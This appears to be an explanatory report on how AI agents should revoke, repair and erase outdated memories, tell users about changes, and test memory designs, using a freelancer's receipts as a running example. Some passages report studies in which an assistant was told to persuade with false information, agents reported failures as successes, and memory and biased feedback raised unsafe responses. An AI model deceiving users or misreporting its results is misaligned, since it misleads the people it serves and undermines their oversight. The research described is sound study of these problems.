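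*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an old record stays active after circumstances change. In each of 50 runs, a simulated agent did 160 tasks and learned which tool worked for which kind of task. During a 40-task stretch called the full reversal, a different tool became the right one without warning. The table shows how often the agent succeeded during that stretch.

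| Memory | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| No memory | 30.9 |
| Keep every record active | 21.0 |
| Overwrite a record after a new success | 21.0 |
| Clear memory after a failure | 79.6 |
| TEPA | 95.0 |

Keeping every record was worse than having no memory. Overwriting records was no better, because the agent replaced a record only after a different tool had succeeded, and the old record made the agent less likely to try other tools.

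TEPA's remedy is to revoke a record when evidence turns against it, without waiting for a successful replacement. Each record has a key, which identifies its subject, and a value, such as the tool to use. Evidence with the same key supports the record if the value matches and counts against it otherwise. With *s* pieces of evidence for the record and *f* against, its score is

(*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2)

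TEPA revokes a record if its score falls below 0.3 after at least five observations, or if its recent success rate falls below 0.34. Revoked records move to an archive that ordinary searches skip, but new evidence can later restore the old value.

The recent success rate matters most for long-established precedents. A record with 40 successes would need 95 failures in a row to bring its overall score below 0.3. If the agent looks only at the last three uses, two failures are enough.

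The simulated agent was a fixed program rather than a language model, so the 95% shows how quickly the revocation rule reacts, not how well a real agent would do. In a test where a language model answered questions about facts stated outright in the text, overwriting and TEPA both scored 89%, while keeping everything scored 58%. Overwriting therefore works when someone announces the change. In a test with changing preferences, a version of TEPA did about as well overall as having no memory, so it prevented the harm but showed no benefit from remembering.

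TEPA also needs accurate keys. When a fifth of the keys were wrong, its success in the full reversal fell from 95% to 78%. An agent could easily file "skip receipts" and "dislikes paperwork" under different keys. A larger problem for the freelancer's assistant is that nobody reports the failures, so there is nothing to count. The software should revoke a record as soon as the assistant or the freelancer overrules it.

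An agent can roll back by restoring its whole memory or by undoing only what depended on the error. Wang, Yu and colleagues compared several repairs in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026), using 150 shopping, travel and customer support tasks that an agent built on GPT-4o had got wrong because of a known bad memory. Their own method deletes the bad memory, follows recorded links to whatever used it, and keeps anything that has another source. It then reruns only the affected steps that the answer needs.

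| Repair | Correct answer (%) | Failure returned later (% of corrected cases) | Good memories kept (%) | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the whole memory | 41 | 20 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Delete every memory the agent had retrieved | 34 | 43 | 79 | 4.1 |
| Targeted rollback | 85 | 27 | 100 | 5.7 |
| Targeted rollback, rerunning nearly every step | 84 | 7 | 100 | 24.0 |

Targeted rollback fixed far more answers than either method of broad deletion, and it kept the good memories. But more than a quarter of the failures came back when the agent got the same request again, rising to 78% for memories that were simply out of date. Rerunning nearly everything largely prevented this but took about four times the resources, so it makes sense mainly where mistakes are serious.

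The experiment provides less evidence about derived records. The method classified 141 of the 143 as having other support and quarantined none, so nearly all the benefit came from deleting the original bad memories and redoing the work. Its check was also lenient, because it kept any claim that had one unaffected source, even if that source supported only part of the claim.

For most overruled decisions, the best choice is to keep the record but mark it as superseded, then repair only what depended on it. The old record is useful if the overruling turns out to be the mistake. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) takes a similar approach to lessons from past tasks, linking each lesson to its original evidence so that an agent can reassess it.

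### The repair procedure

1. **Mark the record superseded.** Add the date, the reason and a link to the replacement. If the agent is withdrawing its own inference, the replacement should say only what the user actually said, which may be nothing.

2. **Trace its descendants.** Find every record that the agent wrote with the old one in its context window, then every record it wrote from those. Hide them all from searches until the repair is finished, as MemoRepair does. The links must be almost complete. When Zhao, Dai and colleagues removed 1% of them at random, 17.7% of the affected records stayed in use, because one missing link can hide a whole chain. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, recommends logging each retrieval with its query, the records it returned, their sources, and the actions and memories that followed.

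3. **Re-derive or withdraw each one.** Keep a record if other evidence supports all of it. Rebuild summaries and workflows from unaffected sources, starting with those that others depend on, and withdraw the rest. Many will not survive. After corrections, MemoRepair produced valid replacements for 45% of the records it considered rebuilding on one set of tasks and 33% on another. The replacements also need a check of their content, since checking only their format let through 89% of the bad ones.

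4. **Block the old record from ordinary retrieval.** Software should filter it out by its status. The filter must also cover the background process that writes summaries and rules. Auditors can use a separate search.

5. **Replay past cases.** Run them on a copy of the memory, with outside actions such as sending email switched off. Then let the agent update its memory as usual and replay them again, in case the error returns. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, drew on 683 papers and found little evidence about repairing derived records or about whether repairs last once an agent resumes learning.

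### Repairing the receipts store

Suppose the freelancer's assistant has these seven records when it overrules record B in November.

| Record | Source | Result of the repair |
|---|---|---|
| A. January: book software subscriptions as office costs | Freelancer's agreement | Unchanged |
| B. April: "user does not want to be asked for receipts" | Taxi conversation | Superseded by "no stated preference about receipts; ask" |
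| C. May: entered a $60 dinner without a receipt | B | Kept as history, with no weight in later cases |
| D. June: monthly workflow that skips receipts | B and C | Rebuilt with a step that asks for them |
| E. August: "dislikes paperwork; books subscriptions as office costs" | A and B | Rebuilt from A alone |
| F. September: entered an $1,800 laptop without a receipt | D | Kept as history, with no weight in later cases |
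| G. October: look for train receipts in the email inbox | Freelancer's message, with B also in context | Unchanged |

Tracing from B leads directly to C, D, E and G, and through D to F. The assistant can't re-derive C and F, because they record things that happened. It hides them from the search it runs when deciding a new case, and from the process that writes new rules, which could otherwise infer B from them again. It keeps G because the freelancer's message fully supports it.

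In the replay, the assistant should ask for receipts for the dinner and the laptop, book a subscription as an office cost without asking, and look in the inbox for a train receipt. If it still skips the laptop receipt, the trace probably missed something, such as a second copy of the workflow. Chasing the missing receipts and correcting the accounts is a separate job.

Deleting B alone would have left the workflow in D, which skips receipts without mentioning B. Restoring a backup from early April would have removed B through F, but also G, so the freelancer would have had to explain the train receipts again.

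### When the user wants the history erased

Marking a decision as superseded keeps its text, which the user may want to erase. Suppose the taxi was going to a clinic, and the freelancer asks the assistant to forget the trip. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to erasure, with exceptions such as data that must be kept by law. Outside such exceptions, the user's request should outweigh the builder's wish for a complete history. But "forget about the receipts thing" may only mean "stop doing that", so when a request is unclear, the agent should ask what the user means.

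Erasing a decision means changing more records than overruling it does. The assistant could keep record G when it overruled the decision, because G did not depend on the mistake. To erase the decision, it should rebuild or delete every record written with access to the taxi conversation, since any of them might mention the clinic. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) deleted a message containing a secret code but left a summary that repeated it. One direct question then recovered the code in about two-thirds of cases. When they removed or rebuilt every summary that drew on the message, they recovered none. A filter that blocked the agent from saving the exact code again did not help with the copy already in the summary.

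A builder can limit how far each erasure spreads. If a user erases a random fraction *p* of their messages, a record written from *f* messages survives with probability

(1 − *p*)^*f*

If 1% of messages are erased, a record written from 100 messages has a 37% chance of surviving, while one written from four has a 96% chance. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) found a similar pattern in practice. Erasing 1% of messages removed 73% of derived records when the model summarized whole sessions and reused earlier summaries, but only 3.8% when it worked from four messages at a time. The smaller windows also led to better answers.

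Deleted text can also survive in old files and in other records. Ameur and colleagues planted 71 secrets in conversations and then deleted the messages. Someone with all the files and current encryption keys could recover 70 of them after ordinary deletion, and 67 even when each record had its own key, because the model had copied them into other records. Their solution makes the key to each derived record depend on the keys to its sources, so destroying one source key makes every record derived from it unreadable, including copies in backups. With this method, none of the secrets could be recovered. They also found that when someone deletes a memory in the memory system Mem0, it writes the old text into a history table, which helps auditors but preserves the text the deletion was meant to remove.

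After the agent erases a rule at the user's request, the log can still record that the user requested an erasure and when it happened, without including the rule itself. The software then can't compare new rules with the erased one, but the agent has less information from which to infer what it was.

Even complete tracing can't remove what other messages reveal independently. A pharmacy bill and a calendar entry might point to the same clinic. *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) put 456 secrets into long conversations, along with ordinary messages that together implied them, then deleted the messages that stated each secret and everything derived from those. A model shown the related messages left in memory could still work out 85–99% of the secrets, depending on the system and model. It recovered far fewer through the systems' own searches, so an assistant that fails to answer a question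 about the clinic may still have enough information in memory to answer it.

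## Telling the user and protecting what they relied on

Correcting the assistant's memory in November does not bring back the receipts the freelancer threw away over the summer. The freelancer also doesn't know yet that anything has changed. Courts face a similar problem when they overrule a decision, because people may have signed contracts or paid taxes relying on it.

### How courts limit the harm of a change

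Courts normally apply a new ruling retroactively, to earlier events as well as later ones. Under prospective overruling, a court applies the new rule only to future events and judges earlier ones by the old rule.

*Great Northern Railway Co. v. Sunburst Oil & Refining Co.* (U.S. Supreme Court, 1932) concerned a Montana refinery that had paid about 12% too much for freight because the approved charge overestimated the weight of its product. A 1921 state decision let customers recover such overcharges. Montana's top court thought that decision was wrong and said it would not follow it in future, but it still let the refinery recover its money because both sides had done business under the old rule. The railway objected to the court rejecting a precedent and applying it in the same judgment. Justice Cardozo replied that the U.S. Constitution leaves that choice to the states.

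For federal law, the Supreme Court later took the opposite approach. In *Harper v. Virginia Department of Taxation* (1993), 421 federal retirees sought refunds from Virginia, which had taxed their pensions but not those of its own former employees. The Court had ruled such taxes unlawful in 1989. Virginia's courts refused the refunds under an older test based on whether people had relied on the old law, whether they could have foreseen the change, and how unfair a retroactive ruling would be. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that once it applies a rule of federal law to the parties before it, other courts must apply that rule to every case still open, regardless of when the events happened. *Harper and Its Aftermath* cites an estimate that refunds across the states would exceed $2 billion. But the Court did not order Virginia to pay refunds, and left the state some choice of remedy.

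English judges have been wary of prospective overruling too. In *National Westminster Bank Plc v Spectrum Plus Ltd and Others* (2005), the House of Lords overruled a 1979 decision about loans secured on the money that a company's customers owe it. That decision let a bank get paid ahead of certain other creditors if the company failed. The bank asked the judges to change the law only for future loans, and they refused. According to the law firm A&L Goodbody's *Banking Case Law* (2005), they thought protecting the bank would deprive those other creditors. *Why Spectrum Plus is bad news* gives an estimate that the ruling affected more than 550 insolvencies.

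Courts have several options between full retroactivity and a purely prospective ruling. Lord Nicholls explained in *Spectrum Plus* that a court can apply a new rule to the future and to the parties in the case, or extend it to other cases already before the courts. It can also delay the change. In 1985 the Supreme Court of Canada found Manitoba's laws invalid because the province had published them only in English, but let them stay in force while the province translated them.

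Courts can also reduce the harm of changing the law by warning people first. Addy (2005), in *Re Spectrum Plus Limited*, describes a debate, centered on a judge's comments in an earlier case, about whether the 1979 decision was correct. Banks that kept using the old wording after those comments took a known risk. In *Sunburst*, the railway knew that the approved freight charges were provisional, and Cardozo called them "a prop for conduct while they stood". An agent can give a similar warning by saying "I'm booking these fees as office costs for now, but your accountant may want them elsewhere." The warning works only if the agent saves it for real doubts, because a user will soon ignore an assistant that calls everything provisional.

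### Is a purely prospective ruling legislation?

The main objection to prospective overruling is that courts exist to decide disputes about past events, while legislatures make rules for the future. Lord Nicholls summarized it as "judicial usurpation of the legislative function", according to the case note *Former HL decision in Siebe Gorman overruled*, but he still thought the top court could overrule prospectively in exceptional cases. In his concurring opinion in *Harper*, Justice Scalia called prospective rulings "the born enemy of stare decisis" because lawyers had promoted them partly to make overruling easier.

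The constitutional part of the objection mostly does not apply to an agent, because an agent has to decide how to do future work, such as entering next week's expenses. But the user has a role a little like a legislature's. The agent can withdraw its own inference without taking anything away from the user, whereas a new general rule, such as "receipts for everything over $25", is the user's to choose, so the agent should propose it.

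Scalia's complaint is more relevant, because an agent that never has to revisit old work will find it easy to change its practices and may do so too often. A change that applies only to future work also does nothing for the person who exposed the mistake. If the freelancer complains about the missing laptop receipt, it would be absurd for the assistant to reply that its new practice starts with the next purchase.

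### Four choices for an agent

An agent that has overruled a practice can choose when the change takes effect and how far back it reaches.

| Choice | What favors it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Change now | Each further use does harm, and waiting helps nobody | Ask for a receipt for the next purchase |
| Change from a stated date | The old practice is tolerable for a while, and the user needs time or a clean break | Start a new expense category on January 1 |
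| Keep the old practice for work in progress | Switching halfway would cause more trouble than finishing | Finish a client's project under the invoice terms already agreed |
| Reopen past work | The errors still matter, and someone can still correct them | Look for the laptop receipt before filing the tax return |

An agent can combine these. The assistant should start asking for receipts at once and also go back over the purchases since April.

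A change that isn't worth making immediately can be worth making from a stated date. In the earlier example about payment-processing fees, changing the category with 40 fees to come would save $96 on average but cost $150, mostly for relabeling old entries. Suppose 30 of those fees come after January 1. If the assistant switches categories then and leaves this year's entries alone, the expected saving drops to $72, but the cost might drop to $20.

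*Harper*'s limit to open cases is a useful guide to how much past work to reopen. The freelancer has not yet filed a return covering the laptop, so finding its receipt can still prevent a problem. If a mistake affects a return already filed, the assistant should tell the freelancer rather than quietly edit the old records, and suggest asking the accountant, since the law may require a correction. Once an entry is found to be wrong, someone still has to choose how to repair it, just as Virginia still had to choose a remedy. The freelancer might find the receipt, get a copy from the shop or give up the deduction.

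### How users react when an assistant changes

The best evidence on users' reactions comes from products that people were attached to. In February 2023, after an order from Italy's data protection authority, the maker of the AI companion app Replika removed erotic role play without telling users. Companions that used to flirt began replying "let's change the subject". In March the company let people who had signed up before February restore the old version. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analyzed 12,793 posts from Reddit forums about the app. After the removal, negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, while positive ones rose from 24 to 60. A different Replika update that June produced no such shift, so a general dislike of change doesn't explain the reaction. The data can't separate the effect of losing the feature from the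 effect of getting no warning.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and restored it within days, after protests. In February 2026 it retired the model from ChatGPT with about two weeks' notice.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 posts from the August protest. About 13% described depending on the model for work or other practical tasks, and 27% described an emotional attachment. Posts that mentioned losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights (28% against 15%), but not clearly more likely to express grief. This suggests that some users minded how OpenAI made the change as well as what they lost, though the link is not very surprising, since complaining about losing a choice is already close to talking about rights.

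*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers both events using 61,846 posts. Among posts that made a specific demand, 46% wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions or answer for them, 42% wanted access to the model, and only 1% asked for compensation or another specific remedy. Posting peaked around the February retirement, so two weeks' notice did not satisfy these users. All the posts carried the protest's hashtag, so they are a poor guide to users in general. A language model classified the posts, and Wu has not finished checking how it classified the demands.

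Users may need support during a change as well as notice of it. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) describes a study of 30 disruptions to AI companions, in which several immediate reactions were worse when users had less support. This is a correlation, and the most upsetting changes may also have been the worst managed.

Few people will mourn a bookkeeping practice, but the freelancer will probably still demand an explanation, because they can't correct the accounts without knowing what happened.

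### Trust in an assistant that keeps being wrong

The freelancer's seven months without complaint about the missing questions should not be taken as approval. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that show why.

Students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant. The researchers chose which answer the assistant would argue for. In the first four conversations, it was always right for some students and always wrong for others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. Only some students found out the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows the percentage of students who adopted the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation.

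| Fifth question | Learned the correct answers? | Assistant had always been right | Assistant had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the student was unsure about | Yes | 95 | 61 |
| One the student was unsure about | No | 90 | 89 |
| One the student had confidently got right | Yes | 67 | 21 |
| One the student had confidently got right | No | 38 | 48 |

Students who didn't have the correct answers followed an assistant that had been wrong four times about as readily as one that had been right four times. (The gap between 38% and 48% could be chance.) Those who were unsure rated the unreliable assistant as wrong somewhat more often, but this suspicion hardly affected what they did. Trust also started high and fell only when students saw evidence of mistakes.

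The participants were psychology students having five short chats, and the assistant ran on GPT-4.5, a model OpenAI has since withdrawn. The assistant was also told to persuade them, using false information if necessary. The exact rates may not apply to an ordinary assistant, which doesn't set out to mislead. But the freelancer is like the students who never saw the answers, because the tax office may not query a missing receipt for years.

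The freelancer may therefore accept a mistaken correction as readily as the original mistake. When an agent tells a user about a change, it should point to something the user can check independently, such as the original message, the official rule or the accountant's advice.

### Reliance or comfort?

A user relies on a practice when they do or arrange something because they expect the practice to continue. The freelancer who stopped keeping receipts relied on the assistant without ever seeing its note, because the assistant never asked for receipts and so gave the impression that nobody needed them. The assistant helped cause the problem, so it should help find replacements. A user who carries on after a clear warning has a weaker claim, as the banks did in *Spectrum Plus*.

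Comfort means only that the user likes the practice. That is reason enough to keep a harmless habit, such as giving short answers, but a poor reason to keep a harmful one, though the agent can still end it tactfully. The freelancer may enjoy never having to look for a receipt, but the tax office could still reject the deduction.

When a user has relied on a harmful practice, the agent should usually help them adjust to the change rather than continue the practice. The agent also has to consider whether protecting the user would harm someone else. The House of Lords could have protected the bank only at the expense of other creditors. Similarly, an assistant that has been adding an improper fee to a freelancer's invoices can't keep charging the client just because the freelancer has budgeted for the income.

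Emotional attachment is harder to classify. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes the attachment a safety concern. OpenAI had already withdrawn an April 2025 update to GPT-4o because its answers were too flattering, and users' fondness for the flattery is not a good reason to bring that update back. But someone who talks to the same companion every night has arranged part of their life around it. They have a good claim to advance notice and support, because a sudden end can hurt them even when ending the practice is right.

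### What a good notice says

A notice should tell the user what the agent did before, why that was wrong, what will change, what the user should check, and how to object. The assistant could write this to the freelancer:

> Since April, I have entered 31 of your expenses without asking for receipts. I had saved a note that you didn't want to be asked, but you never said that. I wrote it after you couldn't find one taxi receipt. I'm sorry. From today I'll ask for a receipt with each expense, though I can ask only above a certain amount, or once a month, if you'd prefer. Could you look for the receipt for the $1,800 laptop I entered in September, then the one for the $60 dinner in May? I can search your email for the rest. Your return isn't due until April, so there is time to ask your accountant about any you can't find. I haven't changed any amounts or deductions. Here are the full list of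 expenses and our conversation from April 15.

The notice mentions the laptop because that example shows most clearly how the old and new practices differ. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested this idea with a simple game in which an agent collects colored balls and avoids lava. Participants corrected the agent's moves, then judged whether the resulting update had improved it. They judged more accurately after watching the old and new versions side by side in a situation where their scores differed most. This helped particularly when the update had made the agent worse, since people tended to assume that their feedback had helped. The results may not carry over from a game to bookkeeping, but one revealing example is also quicker to read than a description of the whole change.

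A poor notice might read:

> I'm so, so sorry! I feel terrible about letting you down, and I completely understand if you've lost faith in me. Your trust means everything to me. I've now made some improvements to how I handle your expenses, so you don't need to worry about a thing!

This version apologizes at length but never mentions receipts. It invites the freelancer to comfort the assistant. Its last sentence is also false, because the freelancer has to find a laptop receipt. One "sorry" is enough, though that is a judgment about manners, not a research finding.

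The agent should also say in the notice who made the change. The users of AI companions in *Large Language Lovers* (2026) generally saw model changes as outside forces acting on their companions. If an operator's new rule or a new model caused the change, the agent should say so, because the user may need to complain to the company.

The agent should send the notice no later than the first time it acts differently. The notice should appear in the conversation, where the user will see it, and not only in a memory log. Waiting can make the problem worse, since receipts fade and shops delete old records. If the freelancer is rushing to meet a deadline, the assistant can send one sentence now and the details the next day. If the freelancer doesn't reply, the assistant should keep asking for receipts and send a reminder well before the return is due.

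### When should the agent ask first?

The agent can act first and explain afterwards if it is withdrawing something it had only inferred and the user can easily reverse the change. It should ask first if the user confirmed the old practice, if the change is hard to undo, or if there are several reasonable replacements. If waiting would do harm, it can pause the disputed action while it asks. It does not need to ask or send a separate notice about a trivial change, such as correcting the spacing in its own notes.

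Questions cost the user time, so the agent should ask one only if

*p* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the answer will change what the agent does, *L* is the loss that change would avoid, and *c* is the cost of the interruption. If a question takes 50 cents' worth of the freelancer's time and has a 10% chance of changing the outcome, it is worth asking only if a mistake would cost more than $5. A parking fee that could cause a $2 loss isn't worth asking about by itself. But a single question covering 20 such fees could save $4 on average, so the assistant should wait and ask about them together.

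The formula also shows how repeated questions lose value. A freelancer who gets the same question every day may start answering "yes" without reading it. The assistant then learns almost nothing from the answers, so *p* falls toward zero while the interruptions continue. After two or three similar questions, the assistant should ask for a rule instead, such as an amount below which it doesn't need to ask.

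Before releasing a change meant to make an assistant ask fewer questions, a builder should test it. *Safe Personal RSI* (2026), which studies updates to a personal health assistant, warns that an update can also change how the assistant interprets other people's requests or reports what it has done. An assistant that has learned to ask less about parking receipts should still ask before sending the freelancer's accounts to someone who requests them by email.

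## Testing a memory design

An agent can follow a precedent that it should have dropped, or drop one that it should have kept. A test of a memory design has to count both errors, each as a share of the cases where the agent could have made it:

wrong-keep rate = precedents wrongly followed / all precedents the agent should have dropped

wrong-drop rate = precedents wrongly dropped / all precedents the agent should have kept

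A useless agent can get a perfect score if a builder reports only the wrong-drop rate or only the wrong-keep rate. The first is 0% for an agent that never changes anything, and the second is 0% for an agent that abandons every practice at the first hint. Overall accuracy isn't much better, because if 90 of 100 test cases call for no change, the agent that never changes scores 90%. To avoid this problem, Xiang and colleagues designed their benchmark to reward neither always using memory nor always ignoring it.

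Ding and Wu (2026), in *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms*, measured similar rates for six memory systems on 56 short episodes. Their rates are broader because they count every wrong answer about an episode, including answers about where a fact came from. When the system should have kept what it had, Cognee got 11.6% of answers wrong and A-MEM 14.3%, a difference of three answers. When the system should have accepted an update, Cognee got 25.0% wrong and A-MEM 8.9%. Reporting only the first rate would have put Cognee on top. Graphiti and LangMem had nearly the same overall accuracy, but Graphiti was better at recalling old values and LangMem at giving current ones.

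### Recurrence, questions and time

A builder should also measure the recurrence rate, which is the share of overruled precedents that the agent follows again within a stated number of sessions. The rate depends on that number because an error has more chances to return over more sessions.

An agent could bring both error rates close to zero by asking the user about everything. The builder should therefore count a question as neither keeping nor dropping a precedent, and should report how many questions the agent asked per session and how many of the answers changed what it did.

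Finally, the test has to run for many sessions. *DynamicMem* (2026) found that memory systems were 70–89% accurate soon after a user's preference changed. As the history after the change grew, A-MEM fell from 89% to 39% and SimpleMem from 89% to 47%. Two systems that store each new statement alongside the old one fell less, from 88% to 63% and from 85% to 59%. A-MEM had the best overall score of the six systems in Ding and Wu's short episodes, so a short test can pick a design that does badly over a longer history. *Reliable Agent Memory through Fine-Grained Transactions* (2026) describes a benchmark that feeds each updated memory into the next update, which lets a builder trace whether one bad update leads to others.

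### A paired test

The best way to measure both error rates is to test the assistant twice from the same history, once with a valid reason for change and once without. Suppose the freelancer and the assistant have agreed to book software subscriptions as office costs. After some weeks of this, the builder makes two copies of the assistant's memory. In the test with the first copy, the freelancer's accountant writes, "Please book subscriptions under software from now on." In the test with the second, the accountant writes that some clients book subscriptions under software but the freelancer needn't change anything. The messages share a subject and most of their words, so an assistant can't pass the test just by reacting to any mention of subscriptions.

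The builder then asks the assistant to book a subscription at three points.

| When | Correct category, with a valid reason | Correct category, without one |
|---|---|---|
| Before the message | Office costs | Office costs |
| Just after it | Software | Office costs |
| Fifty sessions later | Software | Office costs |

If the assistant fails before the message, it never learned the practice, and the builder should report that pair separately. If it switches just after the message but has returned to the old practice fifty sessions later, the precedent has recurred. The builder should run each test on a disposable copy of the memory, so that the assistant learns nothing from the test, and should repeat each test several times and average the results. PersistBench fails a case if any single attempt is bad, which is better for finding weaknesses than for estimating how often the assistant fails.

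Earlier experiments contain parts of this design. PairPref uses pairs, but it changes the circumstances of a request and keeps the history the same. Nakayashiki compared outdated bans with still valid ones, but only at one point in time.

In a test, the assistant should build up its own history. According to *Experience Rot* (2026), agents that have used a tool successfully stop checking its results, and after a silent change to the tool they report failures as successes. Histories that researchers write by hand hide this problem. A run with no memory is also a useful baseline. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) gives agents the same task with no memory, a correct memory, an outdated one, or both the old and new facts. In one set of tasks, the prompt always contains the current fact, so the memory caused any drop below the no-memory score.

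### How the cost of each error changes the ranking

The table gives invented results for three designs on 100 such pairs, assuming every assistant has learned the practice and none asks questions. "Append-only" keeps every record active, "newest record wins" follows the latest one, and "supersession" replaces a record only when the assistant can record a reason.

| Design | Wrong keeps, just after | Wrong keeps, 50 sessions later | Wrong drops, just after | Wrong drops, 50 sessions later |
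|---|---|---|---|---|
| Append-only | 40 | 60 | 5 | 5 |
| Newest record wins | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Supersession | 15 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

In this example, the append-only assistant often misses the accountant's instruction because dozens of old records contradict it. The newest-record assistant nearly always notices the instruction, but it sometimes mistakes the remark about other clients for an instruction too, and it can make the same mistake with later remarks.

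Which design is best depends on what each error costs. These are the totals for the results after 50 sessions:

| Cost of a wrong keep | Cost of a wrong drop | Append-only | Newest record wins | Supersession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | $65 | $40 | $30 |
| $10 | $1 | $605 | $130 | $210 |
| $1 | $10 | $110 | $310 | $120 |

Each design ranks first in one comparison. Supersession does the least total harm when wrongly keeping a precedent is between one-eighth as bad and twice as bad as wrongly dropping one.

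These totals assume that half of all cases call for a change, which is far too many for ordinary use. If only 10 cases in 100 do, and both errors cost $1, append-only costs 10 × 0.60 + 90 × 0.05 = $10.50, supersession costs $11, and newest-record-wins costs $28. In the earlier receipt examples, a wrong keep costs $40 and a needless question costs 50 cents. With those costs, newest-record-wins is cheapest at $53.50, and supersession costs $84.50. A builder might sensibly use different rules for receipts and expense categories.

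With only a hundred pairs, the difference between 10 and 20 wrong keeps has a margin of error of about ten points, so a builder should run more pairs before choosing between two designs this close.

Real measurements show some of the same differences. Zhou and colleagues, who built TEPA, ran a test with changing preferences. After preferences had fully reversed, append-only memory succeeded 14% of the time, compared with 84% for no memory. Over the whole test, newest-record-wins succeeded 69% of the time. Checking new records before adopting them raised this to 86%, and TEPA, which also revokes old records, reached 91%.

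Overwriting a memory can also erase its earlier value, which the two error rates don't measure. In *PACMI* (2026), a system that rewrote memories in place found every directly outdated record but answered only 42% of questions about earlier values correctly. A test should therefore also include questions about the past, such as "Which category did we use last year?"

### Twenty planned changes of preference

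The closest existing test to this one is MemPABench, from *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It measures whether an assistant learns how a user likes to work with it, such as how much detail to give or when to ask before acting. Four simulated users, based on anonymized television characters, each have 99 sessions with the assistant over four months. Each user has 14 kinds of preference, which can differ between work and personal life.

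Five of each user's sessions introduce a planned change, for 20 in all. In one, the assistant handles three errands in a single reply and a cheap flight stays unbooked, so the user tells it to take one errand at a time from then on. The researchers wrote these sessions in advance so that every assistant sees the same change. They tested each preference on a frozen copy of the memory one hour before the change and again after the last session.

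They ran four memory systems with four models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.8-27B, HY4-Preview and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The table shows averages over the four models.

| Memory | Chose the right setting at the end (%) | Right both before and after a change (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6 | 11.2 |
| MemOS | 50.0 | 10.8 |
| Mem0 | 50.0 | 14.2 |
| Search over raw messages | 49.9 | 15.0 |
| Notes file, always in context | 59.2 | 25.4 |
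| Told the right setting | – | 98.3 |

Random choice would score 45.2% in the first column, so three of the four memory systems hardly helped. The main reason seems to be that their retrieval failed. In a sample of tests, they gave the model a relevant preference in only 7 of 334 cases, compared with 60 of 111 for the notes file. In the two cases where the researchers inspected the stores, the preference had been saved but the search had not found it.

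With the notes file, the assistant sometimes applied a precedent too broadly. When a user wanted different things at work and at home, it carried one preference into the other setting 26.9% of the time, compared with 6.0% for the same choice pattern without memory.

The assistant also fails a case if it never learned the old preference, so the 25.4% doesn't mean that it missed three-quarters of the changes. MemPABench doesn't test the assistant just after each change, so Li and colleagues can't tell whether an assistant that failed at the end had missed the change or had noticed it and later gone back to the old preference. MemPABench also has no matching sessions without a valid reason for change, so it can't measure how often an assistant wrongly drops a preference.

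Assistants that made the right choice did not always act on it. One chose to hide its reasoning, as the user wanted, but then gave three reasons under the heading "Why that day:". A test should therefore score what the agent does as well as what it chooses.

### Does memory make an agent less safe over time?

*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models whose memories mixed correct and misleading records. The benchmark has 108 question cases, covering 36 kinds of risk in areas such as health and finance, and 83 workflow cases in which an agent uses tools. Each case has three rounds, and the agent's response is added to its memory after each one. In some runs, a simulated user also praises risky shortcuts and complains about caution, much like the customers in Shao and colleagues' refund example.

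The table shows the average percentage of unsafe responses, calculated from the results for each model. (The averages in the paper's text differ for some rounds.)

| Cases | Biased feedback? | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | No | 76 | 78 | 75 |
| Questions | Yes | 76 | 84 | 86 |
| Workflows | No | 76 | 82 | 84 |
| Workflows | Yes | 75 | 86 | 90 |

Without biased feedback, answers to questions did not get steadily worse. By the third round, the feedback had added about ten points for questions and six for workflows.

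In workflows, Qwen3-32B's unsafe rate rose from 78% to 89% without memory, almost exactly as it did with memory. The apparent decline in safety without feedback may therefore simply reflect harder later rounds. For questions, memory made a large difference from the first round, when Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers 67% of the time with the mixed memory and 27% without it.

Safety instructions reduced unsafe answers to questions in the first round from 76% to 56%, but had little effect on workflows. A tool for correcting memories, combined with web search for questions, usually worked better. For Gemini 2.5 Pro under biased feedback, it cut unsafe third-round answers from 80% to 30%. But the main score counts only unsafe responses, so an agent could score well even if it discarded good memories along with bad ones. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and Xie and colleagues chose the misleading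 memories to cause problems, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use today.

### TAME and harmless tasks

*TAME* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent becomes less trustworthy after harmless work. In its Trust-Memevo benchmark, an agent starts with an empty memory and works through mathematics, science, coding or tool-use tasks, and is told only whether each answer was right. After each stage, the researchers freeze the memory and give the agent separate tests of safety, privacy, robustness and, for some types of task, truthfulness and fairness.

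They tested Qwen3-32B and GPT-5.2 with several memory methods, including one called ReasoningBank. Their own method, TAME, attaches a warning about possible risks to each memory and tracks how useful the memory has been. After each task, a model estimates how much each memory contributed to the result, *c*, and updates its usefulness score *Q*:

new *Q* = *Q* + 0.2 × *c* × (*r* − *Q*)

Here *r* is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed. A new memory starts at 0.5. Its score drops to 0.40 if it was wholly responsible for a failure, but only to 0.49 if it was one-tenth responsible. Memories with higher scores get priority in later searches.

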